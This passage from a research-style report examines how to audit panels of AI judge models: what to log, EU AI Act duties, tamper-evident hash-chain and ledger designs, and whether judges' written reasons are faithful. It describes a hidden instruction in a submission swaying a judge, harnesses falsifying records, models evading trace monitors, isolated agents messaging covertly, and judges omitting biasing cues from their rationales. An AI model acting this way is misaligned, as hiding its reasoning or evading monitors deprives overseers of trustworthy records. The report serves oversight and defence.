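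| Recipients of each message | Did B receive C's argument, or only a summary of it? |
| Model version and host | Would a re-run use the same panellist? |
| Sampling settings, such as temperature and seed | How much could B's vote vary by chance? |
| Whether the answer was new or came from a cache | Is a repeated vote fresh evidence? |
| Aggregation code | Do these votes produce this verdict? |

The rendered input is the complete text that the harness sends to a model after filling in the prompt template. Keeping the submission and the template separately is not quite enough, because the harness may shorten or convert the submission before sending it. If the hidden line was on the last page and the harness cut that page from B's input, the line could not have influenced B directly. In a pairwise comparison, the rendered input also shows which answer came first. MiniMax-M2.7, one of the stronger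 judges that Yang and colleagues tested, changed 14.7% of its verdicts when they reversed the order. A harness that enters "A" for every unreadable reply from the judge also favours whichever answer it labels A.

The exact model version should be recorded because a different judge can give a different result for the same answers. Replacing Qwen3-1.7B with Qwen3-4B raised accuracy on LLMBar from 46.3% to 61.7%, and a record that listed only "Qwen3" would not show which of the two was used.

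An operator should store the aggregation code itself, because a short description such as "majority vote" usually leaves out how to handle ties and abstentions. With the code and the raw outputs, a reviewer can recalculate the verdict without calling any model. Of the available checks, this one requires the least work, and it would catch all the recording errors in B's case.

### What current tools keep

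Many operators run their panels with existing software. TruLens, an open-source library for evaluating AI applications, has a Jury class that sends the same question to several judge models in parallel. According to TruLens' *LLM Jury*, the class returns the combined score along with a text with each judge's score and any explanation the judge gave. The TruLens class reference also lists separate fields for the number of scores received, the scores themselves, their spread and the temperature.

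If a TruLens judge fails or gives no readable score, it gets no vote, and the harness combines the remaining scores. This avoids inventing votes, but it can change the rule used to combine the scores. Suppose three judges vote by majority with a pass mark of 0.5, and one of them fails. If the other two give 0.9 and 0.4, they are tied, and TruLens falls back to the median of the scores, 0.65. An auditor can detect the missing score by comparing the number of scores with the number of judges. The stored list of scores doesn't name the judges, so the auditor needs the accompanying text to find out which judge is missing.

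Arize, the company behind the evaluation platform Phoenix, publishes sample code for a similar jury in *LLM Jury*. The explanation attached to a score lists each judge's label, score and weight, along with any errors. The code skips a judge whose call fails with an error. But if a judge returns a result without a score, the code counts it as 0.0 at full weight, the same as a vote of "incorrect".

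A missing score and a failed call can produce very different results. In Arize's example, the three judges have weights of 1.0, 1.0 and 0.8. If the first two answer "correct" and the third returns no score, the result is 2.0/2.8, or about 0.71. If the third judge's call fails with an error instead, the result is 1.0. A reader may be able to spot the missing score, because the code prints a question mark in the explanation when there is no label. Arize also suggests a variant that returns the winning label by weighted vote. Its explanation gives only the total for each label, so a reader can't tell how each judge voted.

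The members of both juries judge independently, so there are no messages between them to record. Neither jury's result includes the exact input, so an operator would have to keep it in a wider trace of the application or store it separately.

Transect, an open-source package from the UK AI Security Institute and Meridian Labs, keeps a much fuller record. It helps people read long transcripts of AI agents at work by using judge models to label what the agent was doing at each stage. It does not grade submissions. In *Transect*, Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues (2026) describe a reliability audit with a separate entry for each judge and each repetition. The entries distinguish labels from refusals, failed calls and missing answers.

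Transect also has a fallback much like the one in the debate experiment. If a judge's answer leaves part of the transcript without a label, that part inherits an earlier label. Unlike the debate experiment, Transect marks the inherited label as "filled" and doesn't count it as a vote. It also reports each judge's coverage, the share of its entries that contain a real judgement, alongside the agreement figures, because two judges can agree perfectly on the few items that both of them answered. Coverage can't reveal a judge whose entries are missing altogether, so an outsider may still be unable to trust the record.

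Pilditch and colleagues also tell users to keep the source transcripts, category definitions, judging settings, software version and any local changes to the code. The rendered input belongs in a minimum record because the judges in their package label the stages of a run from extracts of up to 300 characters per message, not from the full transcript. The cache belongs there because a new analysis can reuse stored responses from an earlier one, and identical labels are then not evidence of how stable the judges are.

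### What a full record costs

Storage is usually cheap. If five panellists each read a 10,000-token submission twice, the inputs total 100,000 tokens, or about 400 kilobytes of plain text at four characters per token. A panel that judged 50,000 submissions a year would produce about 20 gigabytes, which would fit on many phones. The operator can save space by storing each submission once and recording how the harness assembled the prompts, as long as the exact inputs can still be rebuilt.

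Reading the record takes much more work. Pilditch and colleagues demonstrate Transect on a single run in which AI agents generated nearly 13 million tokens, far more than a person could read closely. A panel's record is easier to search if its fields are separate, because a reviewer can then list every verdict in which the harness supplied the deciding vote and read only those.

Storing the exact input creates a privacy problem, because it contains everything in the submission, such as a student's name or an account of an illness given to explain a late essay. Removing personal details before storage would protect people, but the stored copy would no longer match what the panellists read, and the removal might also delete a hidden instruction in the submission. One compromise is to keep the texts under restricted access until the appeal period ends, then delete them and keep the votes, parser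 status and model versions. An auditor could then still count fallbacks but could not rerun the panel on the same material.

The reasoning traces of closed models are unavailable, so an operator can store only the developers' summaries and should label them as summaries. Transect's judges also work from a summary when the source supplies nothing else. The operator should also record the number of reasoning tokens and the reason the model stopped. These take up almost no space and can show that an answer was unreadable because the model had reached its output limit.

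### Logging duties in the EU

The European Union's AI Act will require some record-keeping for systems it classes as high-risk. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describe two ways a system can qualify as high-risk. It can be a product, or a safety component of a product, that is covered by the laws listed in Annex I of the Act and needs an independent conformity assessment. Or it can have one of the uses listed in Annex III.

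Annex III is the relevant list for grading panels. Its education uses include deciding who gets access to education and evaluating learning outcomes, according to the newsletter datalawgy in *Commission's Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*. The list also covers employment. *Draft Guidelines Clarify Which AI Systems Are High-Risk Under EU AI Act* (2026), a summary by the law firm Wilson Sonsini, gives decisions on recruitment and school admission as examples of high-risk uses. A language-learning app that doesn't lead to accreditation is not high-risk.

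A panel that marks university exams or screens job applicants would probably count as high-risk under the EU AI Act, unless one of the Act's exemptions applies. A panel that ranks chatbots on a benchmark would not, because it makes no decision about a person in any of the areas the Act lists. Adding a human adjudicator does not take a panel out of the high-risk class. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard's *EU AI Act draft Commission guidelines classification high risk AI systems* explains that human involvement doesn't change what the system is used for.

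Three articles set out the logging duties:

- Article 12 requires high-risk systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" throughout their lifetime.
- Article 19 requires providers, who develop a system or have it developed and supply it under their own name, to keep those logs.
- Article 26(6) requires deployers, who use the system in their work, to keep them too.

An exam company that builds and runs its own panel could be both provider and deployer. Article 19, in the copy on artificialintelligenceact.eu, and the European Commission's *Article 26* both require logs to be kept for a period that suits the system's purpose and lasts at least six months, unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise. Six months may be too short for an exam grade that a student can contest a year later. Both duties cover only logs under the company's control,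 which seems to exclude reasoning traces that a model's developer keeps to itself.

The Act is much less specific about what the logs must contain. The European Commission's *Article 12* requires logs that make it possible to identify risks and substantial modifications, and to monitor the system in use. It lists required fields only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, and not for a panel that grades exams. Those fields include the time of each use, the database searched and the people who verified the result.

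Article 12 requires traceability "appropriate to the intended purpose of the system". An operator might argue that a log of verdicts is enough. A regulator could reply that nobody can trace a grade if the log doesn't distinguish a panellist's vote from a default. The wording supports the regulator's reading but does not state it explicitly. The harness in the debate experiment kept a log of verdicts, and its designers could not explain the results.

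These duties do not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the AI Act, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for the products covered by Annex I. Its preamble cites delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities. The law entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force*, a notice from the European transport-technology partnership ERTICO.

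A grading panel in use before December 2027 may be exempt from the duties for longer. Under the amended Article 111, the Act applies to an existing high-risk system only if its design changes significantly after that date. The article doesn't specify whether replacing one panellist is a significant change, although operators will often have to do this when developers retire models. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design stays the same.

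## Can an outsider trust the record?

A log can contain every field a reviewer needs and still be false, because the software that runs the panel also writes the log. In the invented case of the five panellists, suppose the submission's author has complained. The operator could edit the log to hide how B came to change its vote. The usual protection is a hash chain, which makes changes to old entries detectable.

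### Three messages in a chain

A hash function, H, turns a text of any length into a short string of fixed length, called a hash. The widely used function SHA-256 produces 64 characters. The same text always gives the same hash, a single changed comma gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts that share a hash. In a chain, the harness calculates each new hash from the new message and the hash before it:

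h(i) = H(h(i−1), m(i))

Here m(i) is the i-th message, and h(0) is a fixed starting value, such as a row of zeros. Three entries from the example might look like this, with invented hashes shortened to four characters.

| i | Message m(i) | Stored hash h(i) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | B votes fail | H(0000, m(1)) = 5b1e |
| 2 | C repeats the hidden line's request as if it were a grading instruction | H(5b1e, m(2)) = c94a |
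| 3 | B votes pass | H(c94a, m(3)) = 07d3 |

Suppose the operator replaces C's message with a harmless remark about the submission's structure. A reviewer who recalculates the second hash from 5b1e and the new text gets e210, which doesn't match the stored c94a. If the operator overwrites c94a with e210, the third hash, 07d3, no longer matches, because it was calculated from c94a. So the operator recalculates that one too and gets 8f66. The whole forgery takes a fraction of a second and leaves the chain consistent.

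The reviewer can detect a rewritten record only if someone outside the operator's control already holds the old final hash, 07d3. Gutiérrez (2026) makes this point in *A Mathematical Theory of Discursive Networks* about a system much like a panel. In that system, several models answer a question and criticise one another's answers, and another model merges the criticisms into a judgement. The system can log every answer, critique, judgement and revision in a hash chain, but whoever controls the storage can change an old entry and recompute every later hash.

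Gutiérrez also has each agent sign its entries with its own cryptographic key. This would add little in most panels, because a judge model cannot keep a key secret from the harness. The harness would hold B's key and sign for B, so the signature would show only that the harness had approved the entry.

In some log formats, each entry stores the hash of the previous entry but not its own, so nothing protects the last entry. In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) tested a chain of this kind by editing and deleting entries at ten positions in a log of 10,000. The chain exposed the changes at nine positions but missed those to the last entry, which in a panel's log is likely to be the verdict.

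### Merkle trees and outside timestamps

An operator with 50,000 submissions a year can use a Merkle tree to deposit one hash with someone else instead of 50,000. The harness hashes the final hashes in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, until one value, the root, remains. For four submissions with final hashes w, x, y and z, the root is H(H(w, x), H(y, z)). To prove to the third submission's author that the root covers her record, the operator gives her z and H(w, x). She combines them with y and checks that the result matches the published root, without seeing anyone else's transcript. With 50,000 submissions, she would need 16 hashes, or 512 bytes.

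A timestamping authority can then sign the root together with the time, or the operator can publish the root on a public blockchain. Either method shows outsiders that the records existed in their present form by that time, but not when the recorded events took place. For example, an operator could timestamp all first votes before passing on any messages, but the panellists might still have exchanged messages in an earlier, unlogged run.

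Publishing the root also prevents an operator from giving the author one transcript and the auditor another. Both chains would be internally consistent, so neither reader could detect the difference alone. When Bindschaedler and colleagues created forked logs of this kind, they detected none of them using hash chains and Merkle trees alone, and all of them after comparing the logs with a published root.

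### A valid seal on a false record

All these methods protect a record only once it exists. If the harness never logs one of B's answers, the chain has no break to reveal the omission. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (Brömme, 2026) warns that a compromised logging system could suppress the real message and timestamp a harmless substitute.

In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this on coding agents, which are models that read files, run commands and change programs through a harness. They gave one harness, aider, a hash chain over its own record and made it write a false record as it ran. In 14 runs aider left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced. All 28 false records passed the hash chain's verification.

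Dai and colleagues examined sixteen agent frameworks in actual use, and none kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the framework. Three kept a log that allowed additions but not changes, though the framework itself wrote it. The other thirteen had no such log. A language model made these judgements by reading the source code and quoting the relevant lines. A model from another developer agreed on fifteen of the sixteen and gave partial credit on the last. People rechecked other parts of the audit but not this one, so the finding depends on two models' reading of the code, although anyone can look up the quoted lines.

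Records can be wrong without any intent to deceive. SWE-agent, a widely used research harness, accepts one tool call (a request to run a command or another program) per turn. If the model sends more than one, SWE-agent rejects the reply, prompts the model for a single call, and stores neither the reply nor the rejection. In one set of 28 runs of the unmodified software, 19 records lacked tool calls that the model had made, either for this reason or because the harness had rejected an argument. Across all the harnesses, 33 of 365 unaltered records would have misled a reader, and nearly all of those 33 came from SWE-agent.

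A panel's harness can lose evidence in the same way if it retries a judge and stores only the usable answer. Suppose B's first reply was a clear "pass" in the wrong format, and its second was a properly formatted "fail". A record with only the second reply contains nothing false, but it leaves out that B gave both verdicts before anyone sent it a message.

### How often readers notice

Dai and colleagues tested whether a doctored record can be spotted by reading it closely. They used 115 pairs of records, each made up of an original and a copy with a single item removed, rewritten or added. The changes were careful enough that a strong model shown both versions side by side could not pick out the altered one more often than chance. Three models and a panel of twenty people then read the records without the other version for comparison, with three people assigned to each record.

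| Reader | Altered copies called altered | Clean originals called altered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 85% | 42% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Majority of three people | 37% | 10% |

Gemini caught the most alterations largely because it also flagged many unaltered records. If one record in a hundred were altered, about 2% of Gemini's alarms would be correct, compared with about 4% of the human panel's and about 9% of Claude's. None of these readers would be much use for screening a year's verdicts, though an alarm from Claude might justify a closer look at a verdict already in dispute.

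The models found omissions especially hard to notice. When asked whether a record was faithful, Claude said no for 7 of the 14 records with a missing reply, but also for 5 of 13 accurate ones. DeepSeek doubted 8 of the 14 records with a missing reply and 11 of 14 accurate ones. It also could not tell records with an invented sentence from accurate ones, doubting 11 of 14 in both groups. Claude flagged all 14 invented sentences. But when the researchers asked Claude only what had happened in the run, it quoted the invented sentence as the agent's own report all 14 times. A reviewer who uses a model to summarise a panel's record could therefore get a confident summary of something that never happened.

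In 74% to 91% of runs, the models named the fault in the program the agent had worked on. They were worse at judging their evidence. Each model labelled each passage it cited as supported or unsupported by anything besides the agent's own words, and a mechanical check did the same. The models labelled 18 to 55 percentage points more of their citations as supported than the check did.

Stronger models may get better at catching clumsy rewrites, but a well-made omission leaves no trace in the text, so a reader needs another account to compare the record with.

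### A second writer

A second writer is a party, independent of the harness, that keeps its own record of what passes between the harness and the models. Dai and colleagues built one from a logging proxy, a program that all traffic to the model had to go through and that stored every request and reply. Another component logged which processes the agent started and which files it changed. The harness could not write to this record.

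A mechanical check then compared the ledger with the record. The harness had omitted any item that appeared only in the ledger, and had invented or rewritten any item that appeared only in the record. Each record format needed a short rule for dividing the file into items and a list of exemptions for text that a harness may legitimately write itself.

The test with 84 GPT-5.5 runs is the most convincing because the researchers fixed every rule before the first run. The checks reported 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on the 84 clean records. They reported missing items in 15 of the clean records, but SWE-agent really had dropped those tool calls. Finding no false alarms in 84 records is still compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 3.5%.

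The checks did less well in an earlier test on a different set of runs. They reported 109 of 115 alterations, but with the exemptions named in advance they also flagged 37 of 115 unaltered records. False alarms fell to one only after the researchers extended the exemptions, partly in response to those same records. Operators who introduce such a system can expect a period of false alarms for each new record format.

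The researchers also gave a model the rules and the ledger and asked it to get false entries past the checks. All 65 attempts that used new text failed, but all 35 that reused a genuine sentence from the same record succeeded, because the check tested only whether the sentence had occurred somewhere. A stricter version, which matched each ledger item to only one item in the record, stopped all 50 attempts in the next round but flagged 2 of 21 clean records from one harness. This weakness would matter more for panels, because votes are short and often identical. If panellist A wrote "fail", a loose check would accept a false "fail" under panellist B's name. A panel's check should therefore match each vote to a particular call, panellist and round.

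### From coding agents to panels

The result about hash chains applies fully to panels because it depends on who writes the record, not on its subject. The exact reading rates don't carry over. A panel's transcript is usually much shorter than a coding log, which might make alterations easier to notice, but it is also mostly opinion, with few test results or file names to contradict a false entry.

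Comparing two accounts should be easier for a panel. Judges often run no commands, so almost everything that can affect their votes passes between the harness and the models, where a proxy can log it. If the ledger showed two first-round replies from B and the record showed only one, the harness must have discarded a reply. If the record showed a "pass" with no matching reply in the ledger, the harness must have misread B's reply, fabricated the vote or used a parser fallback. If the harness labels its fallbacks, the reviewer can tell them from fabricated votes.

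A harness can also give the model false results. Dai and colleagues changed the output of failing tests to a pass before it reached the model or the record, so the half of the ledger that records model traffic contained the same false result. The other half stored each test program's exit code, which indicates success or failure, and this exposed the change in all 11 runs that had a failing result to alter.

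In a panel, the equivalent would be rewriting C's message on its way to B. A reviewer can detect this from the model traffic alone, by comparing the message C produced with the prompt B received, since the ledger contains both. If a summariser relays the discussion, its input and output also go through the proxy.

The submission is harder to protect. If the harness cuts page six before the first call, the record and the ledger will still match, because both will lack that page. But the author still has the original. The operator could give authors a timestamped hash of the file when they upload it, so that neither side could later substitute another version. A reviewer could then convert the original to text again and compare the result with the first prompt in the ledger.

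### Three designs

Several recent proposals describe checkable records. Bindschaedler and colleagues' Flight Recorder combines a hash chain with Merkle trees and publishes each tree's root on a blockchain. *VCT* (Xing, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes a transcript for chatbot conversations that the user and the server both sign. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a common log format to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical standards.

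| Design | What it guarantees | What it leaves out | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight Recorder, by Bindschaedler and colleagues | Nobody can change or reorder published entries unnoticed, or show two people different histories | Actions that never reach the recorder, the model's reasoning, and messages sent by other routes | About 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event, plus about $2.30 in fees per 100,000 events |
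| VCT, by Xing and colleagues | Neither side can later change or deny what both have signed | Whether an answer is correct, and any prompt that got no valid reply | From under a millisecond to a few milliseconds per operation, and 0.9% more storage with 21 kilobytes of text |
| Audit trail format, by Sharif | Later edits break the chain, and signatures and outside timestamps are optional | The raw inputs and outputs, which it replaces with hashes | None reported |

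At the rate in the table, the Flight Recorder's fees would be about $17 a year for a panel that handles 50,000 submissions. This assumes that each of five panellists votes, sends a message and votes again, which produces 15 events per submission and 750,000 a year. The rate is for a low-cost network built on top of Ethereum, and using Ethereum itself would cost about 3,000 times as much. Bindschaedler and colleagues used mostly synthetic events and estimated the fees from assumed prices. They accept that a timestamping authority may be cheaper and simpler where the parties can agree on one in advance. A university and its students probably can, so the case for a blockchain seems weak there.

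They state that completeness is not one of their goals. If the harness bypasses the recorder, the published root will cover an incomplete log. They suggest that future work could use secure hardware to prove that an unmodified program handled every call, which would make the recorder harder to bypass.

VCT is closer to a second writer, since the model's server has to sign as well. If a user asks for another answer, VCT keeps the first one in the record as a separate branch. For a panel, the operator would be the user, and each model provider would have to adopt the system. VCT records nothing when a call fails and the server returns no valid reply, which would be a problem because a harness might enter a default vote in that case. The author of the submission signs nothing, so the signatures would not protect her if the operator and the provider agreed on a false transcript. Xing and colleagues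 timed only the cryptography and in-memory processing in a prototype, without the network, disk storage or the model.

The August 2026 revision of Sharif's draft distinguishes a log that an agent writes about itself from one that a separate component writes, and recommends a separate component for deployments that need more trust. Sharif argues that an independent recorder has no incentive to alter the log, but this is true only if the recorder is independent of the operator as well as the agent.

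The draft also forbids raw inputs and outputs in the log. This protects privacy, but a reviewer who wants to see what B wrote needs a second store with the full text. The hash in the log only shows whether that text is genuine. For very short outputs, the hash doesn't protect privacy, because anyone can hash the words "pass" and "fail" and see which one matches.

For high-risk systems, the draft requires the software to log certain actions before it carries them out and to log the outcome afterwards. This would be useful to panels. If a panel's harness logged each request before sending it, a lost reply would leave a request without an outcome, and a reviewer would know to ask about it. This works only if whoever runs the harness is honest, since a dishonest operator could leave out both entries.

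Sharif's draft is one person's work in progress and expires in February 2027. *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026), submitted to the same body, proposes a different format. Operators don't yet have a settled standard to follow.

### Who could keep the second account?

The model provider is the most obvious candidate, because it already receives every request. Dai and colleagues retrieved the provider's stored copies of all 708 model calls from their GPT-5.5 runs. Every copy matched their ledger byte for byte, and the checks produced the same findings when run on the provider's copies.

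This is encouraging, but the verification covered only one provider. A panel with judges from three companies would need copies from all three, kept for as long as people can appeal. The auditor would also need a list of every call the operator made. Otherwise, the operator could run the panel five times, keep the result it likes and hand over only the calls from that run. A provider's copies also aren't independent evidence when the provider runs the panel itself.

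An operator that runs a panel of models with published weights on its own machines can keep a fuller record, including the models' reasoning traces. But no outside provider then has a copy of the calls, so the operator loses the easiest way to prove that the record is genuine.

A gateway removes the need to collect records from several companies. It is a program between the harness and all the models, like the proxy in the experiment, and it can log every call in the same format. It must be the only way to reach the models, and someone other than the harness's developers should control it. An operator who also runs the gateway can rewrite its log and the harness's records to match. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that without a copy outside the operator's control, their ledger is only a consistency check. This is still useful because most of the faults described so far (dropped retries, misread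 votes, unmarked defaults) are accidents that an honest operator would want to find. Sending the gateway's newest hash to a timestamping authority every few minutes would also make later rewriting much harder.

A neutral host, such as an exam regulator or a body that several universities fund together, could run the gateway for operators that outsiders have reason to distrust. However, the host would see every submission and could leak it. To prevent this, the gateway could encrypt the texts and give the key to someone else, or send the host only hashes. With hashes, the operator would have to produce a matching text for each one, so any missing text would be obvious. The gateway must calculate the hashes itself, because the host couldn't tell whether hashes supplied by the harness came from the original texts.

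Most panels could reasonably use a gateway that the operator runs, with regular outside timestamps and spot checks against the providers' copies. Panels that decide who passes a degree or gets a job probably justify a neutral host. Storage would not be a serious obstacle in either case. The ledger in the experiment needed to be only 1.08 times the size of the records it checked, although the researchers' version took up 2.78 times as much because they kept a new copy each time a harness rewrote its file.

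### Influence outside the recorded channel

A ledger covers only the routes that have a logger. If panellists can search the web, one of them may read an author's description of her own paper and give it a higher mark. The gateway will log the page if the harness fetches it and passes it on, but may not if the provider runs the search on its own servers. Panellists that share a memory or a folder can also leave notes for one another. B might then change its vote because of a note from C that appears in neither the transcript nor the ledger.

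An operator can remove most of these routes by giving the judges no tools and no memory between submissions. But some panels need tools, for instance to run a program they are grading. Dai and colleagues confined each of their 84 runs to a network whose only exit was the logging proxy, and no outside connection succeeded. Isolation may still fail. METR and Redwood Research, whose August 2026 findings Brömme recounts, reported that supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages on an unsanctioned board. An operator can test the isolation before each batch by running a program that tries to reach an outside address and to leave a file where another panellist could find it. The operator can then store both results with the panel's record.

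## Do the written reasons show why the panel voted as it did?

Suppose the record in the invented case of the five panellists shows that B wrote "C's point persuaded me" before changing its vote to pass, and a second writer has confirmed that record. The reviewer can be sure that B wrote the sentence, but the sentence may still be false, because a model generates an explanation of its vote the same way it generates any other text.

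### Convincing reasons

A reason is plausible if a reader who knows the material finds it convincing, and faithful if it describes what produced the verdict. People also give reasons that are plausible but not faithful. An examiner who marks an essay down because of the handwriting may write that it lacks structure. That may be true, even though it isn't why the mark was low.

Reviewers' approval of a judge's reasons is weak evidence about its verdicts. In *DramaGrow*, Zhang and Su (2026) had the model GLM-5.2 score scripts for short Chinese dramas. When the judge had no marking scheme, a majority of five outside reviewers found its rationale reasonable in 17 of 32 cases. When it had a detailed scheme that required it to quote and locate its evidence, a majority found its rationale reasonable in 30 of 32.

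The scheme did not improve the verdicts. On a separate set of 114 pairs where at least four of five human raters had preferred the same script, the judge agreed with them 55.3% of the time without the scheme and 53.8% with it. Near-ties counted as errors, so the chance level isn't 50%. With the detailed scheme, three identical calls gave the same decision on only 31.6% of the pairs.

Human raters had disagreed on the 32 reviewed cases, so either script may have been defensible. The scheme also nearly tripled the length of the judge's output, which may have impressed reviewers. Still, an auditor who read only the rationales would have thought the second version of the judge much better than the first.

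### The cue test

Researchers usually can't observe what caused a model's answer, so they test faithfulness by adding a cause of their own. They ask a question, then ask it again with a cue that points to a particular wrong answer. If the model switches to that answer, they check whether its stated reasoning mentions the cue. The faithfulness rate is the share of switched answers whose reasoning mentions it.

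Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic ran the best-known version in 2025, in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. As Young (2026) recounts in *Lie to Me*, they added six kinds of hint to multiple-choice questions on academic subjects and graduate-level science. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where the hint had changed its answer, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Reasoning traces that left the hint out tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so a trace's length and apparent care did not show that it was complete.

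Young repeated the test on 12 reasoning models with published weights, using 498 questions. The models switched to the suggested answer in 10,276 cases, and their traces acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them. Individual models' rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, with no clear link to model size. DeepSeek-R1's rate was 74.8%, almost twice its rate in the Anthropic study. Young's hints were more explicit, his definition of acknowledgement was broader, and the model may have been updated, so the increase doesn't show that the model had become more faithful.

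The rate depended heavily on the kind of hint:

| What the hint claimed | Traces that acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| The model had chosen this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| An expert professor believed this answer | 53.9% |
| Tags attached to the question gave this answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grading system expected this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone had obtained this answer from the key without permission | 79.4% |

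The two hints that models least often acknowledged in their traces resemble ordinary features of deliberation. A panellist may see its own earlier vote, and it receives other panellists' confident opinions. If the results carry over to panels, panellists will under-report these influences in their transcripts more than they under-report an obvious attempt to cheat.

The rates above are uncertain. Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether each trace showed that the answer depended on the hint. A second method, which searched for telltale phrases and sent only the unclear cases to three other models, gave 97.3% for the professor hint instead of 53.9%. Many traces apparently mentioned the professor without presenting the opinion as a reason for the answer. Some models may also have switched answers by chance, leaving no influence to acknowledge.

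A higher rate of acknowledging cues isn't always an improvement. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) describes attempts to raise it by adjusting models' internal activity. The researchers warn that the adjustment may only draw a model's attention to the particular cue, without making it more open about its reasons in general.

### Traces and visible answers

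Models mention hints far more often in their reasoning traces than in their answers. By a rough keyword count, Young found a mention in about 87.5% of the traces and 28.6% of the answers. For OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and zero. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) breaks down 10,506 cases in which a hint changed the answer. In 55.4% of them, the model mentioned the hint in the trace but not in the answer, and in 11.8% it mentioned the hint in neither.

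This matters for B because the developers of closed models withhold the traces. Suppose the reviewer starts with a 50% chance that the hidden line swayed B, and assumes that B would mention the line only if the line swayed it. At Young's average rates, finding no mention in B's visible answer lowers that chance only to 0.714/1.714, or about 42%. Finding no mention in B's trace either lowers it to 0.125/1.125, or about 11%. These figures are only illustrations, since a hidden instruction is not one of Young's hints and B may not behave like an average model. But they suggest that the trace is much more useful to an auditor than the rationale.

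### What judge models leave out

In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) ran a cue test on six judge models. The judges compared 100 pairs of factual answers and 100 pairs of stories. The researchers attached an invented label to each text, such as a date or the author's level of education, then swapped the labels without changing the texts. The shift is the difference, in percentage points, between how often the judge chose the first text before and after the swap.

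| Labels | Texts | Judge | Shift | Rationales that mentioned the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Educated or uneducated author | Stories | Qwen3-235B | 74 | 13% |
| Written in 2025 or 1950 | Stories | Claude 3 Haiku | 71 | 0% |
| Written in 2025 or 1950 | Factual answers | GPT-4o | 30 | 0% |
| Written in 2025 or 1950 | Factual answers | Qwen3-235B | 32 | 57% |
| Black or white author | Factual answers | Qwen3-235B | −3 | 46% |

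Claude 3 Haiku's rationales gave no indication that the dates mattered. The last row shows the opposite problem. Almost half of Qwen3-235B's rationales mentioned the author's ethnicity, although swapping the labels made almost no difference to its choices overall. A judge's rationale can therefore leave out a factor that affected the verdict, or include one that had little or no effect.

An earlier study, *The Silent Judge* (2025), also found that GPT-4o and Gemini never mentioned the labels in their justifications. Both studies used judges that are now old. Marioriyad and colleagues also asked the judges for the choice first and the reason second, so a judge that followed this order wrote its explanation after giving its verdict. Current reasoning models may do better, but outsiders can't run the trace version of the test on closed models.

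Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated*, reversed that order. Their judges first wrote notes on each criterion, quoting the passages that supported them, and then had to base their scores on those notes alone, without changing them. To test the method, the researchers showed five small open models false labels for two summaries and then revealed the true ones. The judges changed their verdicts in 76% to 85% of cases when they had given them directly, and in 5% to 22% when they had worked from fixed notes. Asking judges to consider the same criteria without fixing their notes hardly helped.

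Tapwal and colleagues give no confidence intervals, and they tested only summaries. But a panel could easily adopt the method by having the harness store each panellist's notes before the first vote. The notes would not prove what caused the vote, but they would give an auditor reasons that the panellist could not have changed afterwards to fit its vote.

### Are the traces of frontier models still informative?

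*Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) distinguishes faithfulness from monitorability, and an auditor depends on both. Faithfulness is how well a model's trace reflects its internal computation, while monitorability is how well a reader can detect what they are looking for in the trace. A trace can leave out much of the computation and still reveal that a model cheated.

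When OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its model card reported a "substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with earlier models, according to The Stack's *Chief Scientist warns over "unchecked alien intelligence"*. OpenAI tested to what extent the model's traces contained incriminating information when it misbehaved. The LessWrong post *Astra Is Hard to Monitor* quotes the card as describing two sets of conditions, one in which OpenAI left the model alone and one in which it gave the model an incentive to evade monitoring.

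OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* concludes that models of this class could evade its trace monitors under adversarial conditions. It adds that this evidence comes largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade the monitors. It also reports that Astra is less likely overall than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to violate safety restrictions. A panellist that has not been told to hide anything may therefore be easier to read than these tests suggest, though monitorability also fell in OpenAI's standard tests.

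One argument for continuing to read traces is that when a task is too hard for a model to complete without writing out intermediate steps, some of the work has to appear in the trace. OpenAI suggests that the risk of evasion "may largely be bounded to lower reasoning tasks". Young also cites an argument by Baker and colleagues, whose experiment on penalising traces is described above, that traces can be highly informative even when they are not fully faithful.

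This argument seems sound, but it applies better to some panels than others. A panellist that checks a long proof probably has to write out the steps, so an auditor can see where it went wrong. A panellist that decides which of two stories is better may need no written reasoning, so its trace could leave out the real basis of its choice. The set of tasks that require written reasoning is also shrinking. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), citing OpenAI and the UK AI Security Institute, reports that Astra is substantially better than GPT-5.6 at completing tasks without a written chain of thought, and better at controlling what it writes in one.

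Future models may put even less of their reasoning in writing. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture alarms* (2026) describes concern about Astra's use of looped Transformers, which pass data through the same layers repeatedly and so can do more computation before writing each word. Several safety experts told Fortune they worried less about Astra's own traces than about other companies extending the technique until nobody could follow a model's reasoning.

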